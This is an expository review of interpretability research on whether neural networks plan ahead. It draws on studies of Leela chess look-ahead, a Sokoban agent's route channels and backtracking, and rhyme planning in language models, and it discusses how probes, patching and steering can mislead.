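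Pattern recognition and look-ahead are also compatible. Look-ahead requires only that a system use information about future steps to choose the present one, and a pattern that includes a sacrifice, a capture and a checkmate could supply that information. Leela may therefore look ahead by recognising patterns. That would fall short of calculation, but so does much of what strong human players do when they see a familiar combination. For the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, look-ahead along a single line better explains the evidence as a whole. However, they selected puzzles that seemed likely to require look-ahead, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

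### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, since revised) examines puzzles that the same network got wrong. The researchers adapted the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if its remaining layers contributed nothing. This let them see which move Leela would have played if it had stopped at each layer.

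In many puzzles, the winning move was Leela's first choice in some earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. In about 46% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate.

With so many layers, one might favour the winning move by chance. Early layers tend to favour captures, for example, and about 78% of the winning moves in the forgotten puzzles were captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 again reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. A probe identified the third move's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared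 with 90% in solved puzzles.

This is good evidence that Leela looked ahead in many of the forgotten puzzles, but it doesn't establish that look-ahead produced every forgotten solution. Sandmann and colleagues examined the cases where patching had revealed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the final layer. Cutting the connection moved it out of first place in 29.9% of these cases. In the rest, other connections may have carried the same information, or simpler preferences may have been enough to keep the move first.

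Leela may have dropped the winning moves because its late layers favoured safer ones. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues scored the moves that each layer favoured on measures such as king safety and threats, and found that early and middle layers favoured attacking moves while late layers increasingly favoured safe ones. A preference for safety is probably sensible in ordinary games, where giving up a piece is usually a mistake. But when the researchers ran the search that provides Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so Leela's choices were wrong by the standard of its own training.

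To test whether caution was responsible, the researchers steered the network just before its final layer so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved, and steering in random directions helped much less.

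The steering shows that caution was keeping many winning moves out of the network's output, but it is less clear that each recovered move came from look-ahead. On the general set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it was not only recovering forgotten solutions. The winning moves in these puzzles are often sacrifices and checks, so a less cautious network will find more of them whether or not it has looked ahead.

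Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer version of Leela. White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers suppressed a feature that detected one of White's pawns, which seemed unrelated to the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence.

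These failures show that Leela can represent a good outcome without choosing the move that leads to it. Foresight would require Leela to choose its move because of the winning line, and in a forgotten puzzle it doesn't, even if it represents that line. Similarly, we might say that a player who sees a winning sacrifice but loses her nerve and retreats is capable of foresight, but that it didn't determine this move.

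The player may at least have weighed the sacrifice against the retreat, but Leela probably didn't do so properly. The full network also estimates who is winning. When Sandmann and colleagues showed it the positions after the winning move and after the move it had chosen, it rated the first higher in 97% of forgotten puzzles. So it could recognise the better outcome from the resulting positions, but it didn't make full use of that ability when it chose its move.

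## What did researchers find inside an agent that solves Sokoban puzzles?

Nobody has shown Leela forming a plan, finding a fault in it and replacing it with a better one. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires this kind of evaluation, and they looked for it in an agent that plays Sokoban. A plan in Sokoban is a set of routes across a small board, so researchers can draw it and watch it change.

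In the version they used, the board is 8 by 8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, so the level is lost if that corner isn't a target. A less obvious mistake is to push a box into a passage that the player will need twenty moves later.

The agent has the same design as the one Guez and colleagues tested, and it learned from reward alone, with no solved puzzles to copy. Its three-layer network runs three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square, which it carries over from one move to the next. Unlike Leela, the agent can therefore form a plan and keep it until it is time to carry it out.

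### Reading the agent's routes

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would track, for each square, whether it will step there again and from which direction, and whether it will push a box off the square and which way. They trained probes to read this information from the agent's memory. The simplest probe used only the 32 numbers that the memory holds for the square.

The researchers scored predictions of box pushes in each direction using F1, which combines the share of predicted pushes that happened with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicted. A perfect score is 1. In the second layer, the simplest probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 across the four directions.

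A probe might do well because the answer is obvious from the board, so Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board. Probes given one square scored 0 for three of the four directions, but this is a weak comparison because one square reveals very little. Probes given a 3 by 3 block of squares scored only 0.40 to 0.42, while those given the same block of the agent's memory scored 0.93 to 0.94. So the agent's memory contains information about future pushes that a simple probe can't get from the nearby board, but these results don't show whether the agent uses it.

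### Plans that grow and change

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until the two met. The agent could extend several routes at once. The routes often contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but the agent nearly always corrected them later.

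Some of the changes look like evaluation. In one level, the first route was a short one that took a box down a corridor to the nearest target, but the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the agent at first had two boxes heading for the same target. One box couldn't reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the agent had redirected the other box.

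These are selected examples from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. In a more systematic test, one box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target looks like progress but seals the corridor. Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels for each of several corridor lengths. The agent solved at least half the levels with 2-square corridors without extra computation, but it needed three extra steps of computation before its first move to do as well with 14-square corridors.

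The drawings suggest why the extra steps helped. During those steps, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the agent changed its first push and moved the box aside instead. Extra time could also help just by letting information cross the board, but in these levels that is nearly the same as planning, because the information is a route.

The agent also seems to take extra time to plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that the agent sometimes walks in a loop before touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. The plans that researchers decoded with probes at the start of these loops were worse than usual for that stage of a level, and they improved faster during the loops than at other times. When the researchers gave the agent six extra steps of computation before its first move, about 75%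 of the early loops disappeared.

Bush and colleagues then changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another way round. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of the five published examples and kept to the old route in the other two. They suspect that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops looking for improvements. People do this too, as when a driver keeps taking the usual road after a bypass has opened.

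### Giving the agent a different plan

Bush and colleagues changed these routes to test whether the agent acts on them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares along the short route, and its direction for an arrow to the first square of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random directions of similar size.

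| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Random control | Agent pushes the box the long way | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long way, and in the examples they drew, the agent filled in the rest. We would expect this if the arrows belong to a plan that the agent keeps developing. But part of the effect came from the "never" markings that closed off the short way. Without them, the interventions worked less well, especially on the agent's own path.

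A further experiment comes closer to showing backward planning. Bush and colleagues made another 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. In one version, they added a single arrow at the entrance, representing the agent stepping into the corridor. Adding it in the second layer was highly successful at making the agent push the box out of the way first. Altering a later step had led the agent to change an earlier one to make it possible. Jenner and colleagues had no comparable result for Leela.

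*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* raises the objection that these levels were too easy and too artificial, and reports a test on standard difficult levels with a more precise method of changing the activations. Changing a box's arrow produced the intended push in 49.3% of cases, and in 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Changing the agent's own arrows had much less effect, with 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures, so the box routes seem to be the main plan.

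The interventions tended to fail when the new arrow would have left a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one. The agent may have been rejecting bad plans, or the arrows on other squares may have contradicted the new one and disrupted the network, since the researchers changed only one square at a time.

### How the network builds a route

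Probes can detect a plan without showing how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a separately trained network of the same design.

The researchers found that they could read the agent's plans without probes. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, and each of those numbers belongs to a different channel, a grid of numbers covering the whole board. In many channels, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction. One channel might represent pushes to the right, and another pushes down. Some channels hold moves up to about ten steps away, and others hold later moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a channel for later moves holds the second push until the first is over.

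Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of routes in this way. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels carried over from earlier computation, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't explain the difference.

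The network builds routes with kernels, which are small grids of learned weights that it applies in the same way at every square. When the channel for pushes to the right has a high number on one square, one kernel raises that channel's number on the next square to the right, where the pushed box would land. This extends the route by a step. Another kernel extends a route backwards from a target. The kernels that let a route turn a corner are weaker, so routes tend to go straight where possible.

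These kernels encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a world model, or transition model, although nobody built one into it. Another part of the model comes from the negative numbers that walls and other obstacles produce, which stop a route from passing through them.

When there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but within two steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

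### One blocked route, step by step

Negative numbers also let the network abandon a route it has already begun. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this in a 20-by-20 level where the route from the box to the target has to wind around walls.

1. The network starts one chain of activations at the box and another at the target. The first grows forwards and the second backwards.
2. The backward chain comes to a junction, where it could continue upwards or turn left. Because it is tracing the route in reverse, continuing upwards means that the box would arrive from above, by a push down. Turning left means that it would arrive from the left, by a push to the right.
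3. Going straight on produces the higher number, so the "down" channel suppresses the "right" channel at the junction, and the chain continues upwards.
4. The chain meets a wall, turns, and then runs into a second wall. It can't go any further.
5. The second wall produces a negative number in the channel. The kernels that extend routes now carry this negative number back along the chain, weakening it square by square.
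6. The weakening reaches the junction. The "down" channel no longer suppresses the "right" channel there, and a new chain sets off to the left.
7. The new chain meets the one growing from the box, and the network has a complete route.

Programmers call this backtracking. To check that the negative number caused the backtracking, the researchers made the numbers near the second wall positive. The network then failed to back out of the dead end and drew a route through the wall.

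They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. Making that number positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that negative numbers have other uses in the short-term channels, including the competition between directions. That plausibly explains the lower figure, but they didn't filter out those cases to test it.

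### How demanding a definition does this meet?

The Sokoban agent is the strongest case of planning among the systems described so far. It forms routes, drops some because of where they lead, and acts on the ones that remain. In the blocked level, the network extends a route that fails, and this changes its choice at the junction. The rabbit couplet gave no evidence that Claude worked out where either candidate word would lead.

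It is less clear whether the agent also searches. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't compare several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The researchers had found no evidence that it represents two plans at once or assigns a value to each. Later work found that it does represent competing routes at once. The numbers in the channels also behave somewhat like values, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them.

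However, the network compares routes crudely. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two half-built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares still to fill in. It chose the longer one, which reached the target with a higher number. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first, which is usually also the shortest. So it does evaluate routes, but mainly by whether they connect. A person looking for a way out of an unfamiliar building might do no more than this.

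The mechanism also helps address an earlier worry about backward planning, that training might install a separate fixed link for every situation a system handles well. Here the same few kernels work on every square and build routes through wall layouts the network has never encountered. They also work on boards larger than the 10 by 10 grids (including outer walls) used in training, once researchers replace the network's final component, which accepts only that size. The network could then solve winding levels of up to 15 by 15 squares, but on larger boards its routes faded before they were complete. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, the network solved winding levels of up to 25 by 25. They chose this change based on their account of the mechanism, so its success is evidence for that account.

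But this network is small, with about 1.3 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than Leela's. Its memory has the same layout as the board, which makes routes easy to represent and easy for researchers to find, whereas a language model has no such map of the essay it is writing. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the result isn't a fluke of one training run. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design, and in an agent like the original that plays a simple version of Pac-Man. They say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

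Even this network isn't fully understood. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of its channels, and they can't explain how it determines when to switch from one box to another. Slightly moving an obstacle or the agent sometimes changes which plan the network follows, and they couldn't find out why.

The largest gap concerns the agent's goals. Each level puts the targets in new places, so the agent plans for outcomes it hasn't aimed at before, but the goal is always to get boxes onto targets. The kernels that start a route respond to boxes and targets, and nobody has shown that the agent could plan to keep a box off a target or leave one in an unmarked corner. The experiments changed the agent's routes and the walls, but not its goal, which was the only one it had ever been rewarded for.

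## Could the supposed plans be nothing more than correlations?

Many of the findings about rhymes, chess moves and box routes began with researchers reading a future step from a network's activations. A sceptic can reply that this would have worked whether or not the network had a plan, because an observer with a detailed record of the present can usually predict what comes next.

This charge is especially strong for language models. When a program always picks the most probable token, as it did for the rabbit couplet, the first line determines the second. A powerful enough probe could therefore predict "rabbit" from the words "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" alone, for example by imitating the model. The activations at the line break carry a good deal of information about the first line, so it would be unsurprising if they also carried information about "rabbit", in the same sense that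 a pine cone's scales carry information about coming rain.

The sceptic might mean that the probe predicted the future word by combining information that the model itself never combined, or that the model did combine it but didn't use the result. Researchers can test both possibilities, but they need a different test for each.

### When the probe does the work

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a test for probes. Suppose researchers have trained a probe to read each word's part of speech from a model's activations. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. They then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model can't have learned the labels, because the researchers made them up, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each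 word and memorising its label.

One probe might score 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the random labels, while another scores 94% and 60%. We learn more about the model from the second, even though it is slightly less accurate on parts of speech, because it is much worse at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity.

A probe can easily memorise rhymes. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the second may well end in "night". A probe at the line break could detect "fright" in the activations and predict "night" because it learned from other couplets that the two tend to go together. Its prediction would be correct even if the model had only processed "fright" and had not planned a rhyme. To test for this, researchers could use a control task that pairs each word at the end of a first line with a random word, and check whether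 the probe learns those pairs just as well.

Passing such a test shows that the activations make the information easy to read, but the model might still ignore it.

### Early claims based on decoding

In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues (2023) showed that a probe can, to some extent, predict tokens beyond the next one from a model's activations at a single position. They didn't call this planning, and they were right to be cautious, because many phrases are predictable several words ahead. Once a text about New York reaches the word "Statue", for example, an observer can expect both "of" and "Liberty".

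In one experiment in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), a model had to continue a story by introducing a new animal, and a probe predicted the animal from the model's activations on the prompt. Dong and colleagues called this planning.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated this experiment and then tested whether the models used the information the probe had detected. They gave several models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and kept the cases in which a model introduced one of the four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first. The researchers then replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If those activations had determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other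 one. The models switched less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original animal. Llama-3-8B switched more often than the rest.

This doesn't prove that the models had no plan. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the last token of the prompt, so a plan stored at several positions could have survived. But they also had reason to doubt that there was a plan, because the words before the animal didn't prepare for it. In one story "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but "small" and "curious" could describe many other animals. At the very least, the probe's success was poor evidence of planning.

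### Preparation or by-product?

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two reasons a model's activations might contain information that helps with later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the present token. This might make the present prediction worse, since the model can do only so much computation for each token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the information that best serves the present token happens to serve later ones too. For example, a model that recognises a recipe needs that information for the next word and for the words after it.

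To distinguish planning from correlation, Wu and colleagues changed how they trained the model. In ordinary training, a mistake on a late token leads to adjustments in what the model computes at earlier positions, which encourages pre-caching, or computing information early for later use. Their "myopic" training blocked those adjustments. The model could still read whatever was at earlier positions, but it wasn't trained to put anything there for later use. If it predicted text almost as well as an ordinary model, pre-caching couldn't be very important.

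They first checked that a transformer can learn to pre-cache at all. At each step n, a small two-layer network received a random number x<sub>n</sub> and a switch z<sub>n</sub>, which was either 0 or 1. It had to output

y<sub>n</sub> = z<sub>n</sub> × [sin(10x<sub>n−1</sub>) + … + sin(10x<sub>n−10</sub>)] + (1 − z<sub>n</sub>) × x<sub>n</sub>.

When the switch is 0, the network only has to repeat the current number. When it is 1, the network needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which are hard to compute all at once. Computing and storing each sine when its number arrives is much easier, although that sine is never part of the current answer. The network learned to do this under ordinary training. When the switch was 1 30% of the time, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic network and the 1.26 that always answering zero would give.

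The results were very different for ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with a design from 2019, in both ways and measured its loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could see only the current token. Access to the earlier text therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 for the ordinary model and 1.93 for the myopic one, so about 94% of the benefit came without any deliberate preparation.

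Preparing for later tokens also only slightly worsened GPT-2's predictions of the next one. A new model could use all its computation to predict the next token, because an ordinary GPT-2 supplied it with activations for the earlier positions. The new model's loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Pre-caching seems to become more important as models grow. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap between the two widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. However, these models had already been through ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect how badly myopic training disrupted what they had learned.

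Size can't be the only factor, though. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories. The models' loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a much larger gap than GPT-2's. They learned basic grammar about equally well with both kinds of training, so they apparently needed pre-caching for something else.

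Rofin and colleagues then examined features in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion adjustable numbers. They removed each feature at positions where it was active and measured how much the model's predictions changed. From this they calculated

Q = total change in predictions for later tokens ÷ change in the prediction for the next token.

A feature with a high Q mainly affects later tokens, which suggests pre-caching. The researchers also trained a simple probe to predict tokens further ahead, and estimated how much the probe relied on each feature. If later tokens were readable because the model had pre-cached information for them, the probe should have relied most on features with a high Q, but it tended to rely on them less. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and conclude that future tokens are readable because predicting tokens at different positions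 takes similar features, not because the model implicitly plans.

This result undermines treating a successful probe on ordinary text as evidence of planning, but it is weaker evidence against planning itself. It is a correlation across many features on general text, and a feature that matters only in the occasional couplet would hardly affect it. Q is also an imperfect guide to which features represent future words. Many of the features with the highest Q related to code or the formal structure of a text. A feature that tracks an open bracket could affect many later predictions without representing any particular later token.

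A more basic problem with using either study to decide whether models plan is that pre-caching and planning are different. The network that stored sines was pre-caching, but it didn't represent a later output and work towards it. A model can also plan without pre-caching. If it writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant", its representation of "accountant" helps with the next token, so even myopic training would encourage the model to form it. Yet this is a clear case of backward planning. Some of the representations that matter most for foresight will therefore also help with the next token.

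### What shared information can show

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning without training a probe to predict the future. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For two things A and B, measured in bits, it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log<sub>2</sub>[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))],

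summed over every pair of values a and b. It is zero if A and B are unrelated. Activations contain too many numbers for this calculation to be practical, so the researchers used another network to compress them into a limited set of codes. They then counted how often different codes occurred together.

Researchers trained small language models on different tasks and measured how much information each model's activations on the prompt shared with its activations as it produced later tokens. When models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. It stayed fairly high when they had to find a route through a network of numbered points. On the shorter routes, the prompt activations shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first, as we might expect if the model worked backwards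 from the goal.

The researchers also looked for signs that the models represented more than one option. Each puzzle had two correct routes and one decoy. For puzzles a model had solved, they compared how much information its activations on the prompt shared with the correct route it hadn't taken and with the decoy. With ordinary next-token training, the ratio of the first to the second was 7.6 for short routes and 1.45 for long ones. The model therefore seemed to carry information about a second solution, though more weakly on the harder puzzles.

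Mutual information can be high even when there is clearly no plan. Suppose a model prints either 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on or 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, each half the time. Let A be its state as it prints the second number, and B the tenth number. Only two pairs of values ever occur, each with probability ½, so

I(A; B) = 2 × ½ × log<sub>2</sub>[½ ÷ (½ × ½)] = 1 bit.

That is the most information two equally likely possibilities can share, yet the model only adds 2 each time. Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so we can't use it to determine whether one state influenced another or both depended on the prompt.

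Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that they don't interpret mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They use it only to make comparisons within a task, averaged over many inputs. A sceptic still has to explain why the model's current state is so much more informative about later steps on one task than on another. For the route task, the sceptic can reasonably answer that the prompt contains the goal and all the connections. The model might also work out which points connect to the goal, and so carry information about both correct routes, without ever comparing them. To show that it considered the second route as an option, researchers would have to change that information and see whether the model's choice changed.

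### A readable rhyme that most models ignore

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) test the sceptic's charge most directly, because they both read information about a rhyme and intervened at the place where they had read it. They studied 14 open models from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui gave each model the first lines of 1,200 couplets and let it write the second lines. They trained probes on 1,000 of these couplets to predict the last word of the second line, and tested them on the other 200. In the largest model of each family, the probe did well at the line break, although the rhyme was on average eight tokens away. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text, and these did no better at predicting eight tokens ahead than a guess based on how common each word was.

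The probes also did much better at the line break than on the first few words of the second line. This is hard to explain if the probes only benefited from a rich record of the text, because the later positions have access to the whole first line and more. The line break's advantage tended to grow with model size, and in the Gemma-3 family it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

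This is about as strong as evidence from probes gets. But the line break might carry information about the rhyme only because the model attends from there to the last word of the first line, and the model might never use that information. The control on ordinary text doesn't rule this out.

So Ma and Rui tried patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the lines were "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They ran a model on the "fright" prompt, replaced its activations at one position with those from the "fear" prompt, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". When this worked, the model wrote lines such as "and hoped that someone would appear". Ma and Rui generated 20 lines per pair, or 100 for each condition.

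The table shows how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break clearly mattered. When Ma and Rui replaced its activations at the line break one layer at a time, the effect peaked at 63% (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. In the early layers, the rhyme depended on the activations at the last word. Around layer 30, the influence of the last word fell sharply and that of the line break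 rose. In the other models, the rhyme depended on the last word in every layer.

Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry information from the last word to the line break. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word, the second line used the other rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the peak effect. Changing the same number of randomly chosen heads had no effect. In a separate experiment, steering at the line break also changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but not in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

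The large Qwen3 and Llama-3 models are the kind of case the sceptic had in mind. Their activations at the line break contain information about the coming rhyme, but replacing those activations barely changes the rhyme. Ma and Rui don't know why Gemma-3-27B is different. Size doesn't explain it, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large.

But at the line break, Gemma-3-27B may store only the sound that the next line has to match. Even an improvising model needs that information, so we can't yet conclude that Gemma-3-27B plans and the others improvise. Ma and Rui counted any line with the new rhyme as a success, so they didn't test whether the model had already chosen "appear". They also didn't test for backward planning. In the five pairs they published, the prompts even supply the first few words of the second line.

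The other models might plan at a different position. Once the network has processed "fright", its activations at that word could already represent "night" as a likely ending. Replacing those activations would then change both the sound and the plan, so we couldn't tell from patching alone which one mattered.

Hanna and Ameisen found some further evidence of improvisation when they traced how the larger Qwen3 models complete couplets. The models usually begin the second line with little planning. Features that indicate the line is about to end then cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. In a small minority of couplets, the model used a feature for a specific word, such as "night", shortly before writing it.

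### Which findings survive

The objection that the supposed plans are mere correlations defeats claims of planning that rest only on reading activations. These include Dong and colleagues' claim about stories, at least insofar as it relies on the probe, and any claim that the large Qwen3 and Llama-3 models plan at the line break because a probe can find the rhyme there. They also include the finding that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to write "rabbit", which came from a description of its activations. Any of these models might still plan, but these readings give us little reason to think so.

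Findings that include a successful intervention are much harder to dismiss as correlations, because a sceptic has to find fault with the intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the second line changed even though the prompt stayed the same, so a correlation between the first line and its likely ending can't explain the result. Correlation also can't explain why the Sokoban agent took a longer route when Bush and colleagues altered the plan they had read from its memory. The chess probe alone could have shown only a correlation, but Jenner and colleagues backed it up with activation patching.

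Ma and Rui's results also make it harder to generalise from Claude 3.5 Haiku to other models. In Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. Finding the same kind of information in a newer model would therefore be very weak evidence that it plans its rhymes.

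## Do interventions show that a plan was there?

Researchers who change a network's activations and see its output change have shown what that change can do. They still have to show that the network was using a plan before they intervened. Similarly, a doctor can make a patient's leg kick by tapping the knee, whether or not the patient was about to move.

### Pushing a network too hard

Researchers who steer a network choose how strongly to alter its internal activity. A large enough change may put the network in an off-distribution state, meaning one that no ordinary text would produce. Its behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

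Some published interventions change features by large amounts. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their level in the source text. They acknowledge that this is an "unnatural strength". In a test on couplets, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied one set of rhyme features by −3 and another by 7. These features are normally zero or positive, so a negative value does more than remove them.

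A strong intervention can also change the output just by disrupting the model. In one programming task, Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for the later word "for", and the result met their conditions for planning, but the model had produced a broken fragment of code. They classed the case as "can't say" because "for" was also in the prompt. Even without that problem, the broken output would have made the case poor evidence of a plan.

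Researchers can check for such effects by intervening just as strongly on something irrelevant. Hanna and Ameisen took sentences in which a model had wrongly favoured "a" over "an" and multiplied the features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", by five. This made "an" more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. However, removing random features sometimes harmed the models' performance. An intervention that produces a specific, predicted change is therefore better evidence of a plan than one that only makes a model worse.

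Researchers can also use gentler pushes. Maar and colleagues subtract the average activation for first lines with one rhyme from the average for first lines with another. This difference provides a natural scale for the push, and they add only 1.5 times the difference at a single token.

Ma and Rui don't have to choose a strength, because they swap in an activation that the model produced on another prompt. As controls, they replaced the activation at the last word of the first line with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and the target rhyme appeared close to 0% of the time. With the pair "fright" and "fear", the real swap produced the target rhyme up to 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B.

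But an activation that is natural in one prompt can be unnatural in another. After a swap at the line break, the first line still ends in "fright", but the activation at the line break comes from a prompt whose first line ends in "fear". Ma and Rui acknowledge that the line break in Gemma-3-27B might influence the rhyme only when someone inserts a new state there.

An experiment by Maar and colleagues on the same model makes this less likely, because they only blocked attention to parts of the first line and inserted nothing. The model could still rhyme when they blocked either the last word or the line break, but it did badly when they blocked both, so it seems able to get the rhyme from either place. Blocking attention is also artificial, but it can't supply a rhyme that the model didn't already have.

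### When the copy differs from the original

Lindsey and colleagues found the "rabbit" features with the help of a replacement model, which might reach the same outputs as the original by different steps. Claude's account of its own arithmetic shows how this can happen. When they asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method gives the right answer, but they found that the model had instead used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit.

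In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match those inside the network. An explanation used to support a claim about planning needs some explanatory faithfulness.

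Lindsey and colleagues call it "mechanistic unfaithfulness" when their graph shows one feature affecting another through intermediate steps that don't exist in the original model. Suppose the sound of "grab it" activates "rabbit" in the original model at the line break and also, by a separate route, leads the model to write "rabbit" at the end of the next line. The early activation and the final word would always occur together, so the replacement model might wrongly link them. Its graph would then show a plan that the original didn't use. Suppressing the early "rabbit" features in the original would expose the mistake, because the last word would stay the same.

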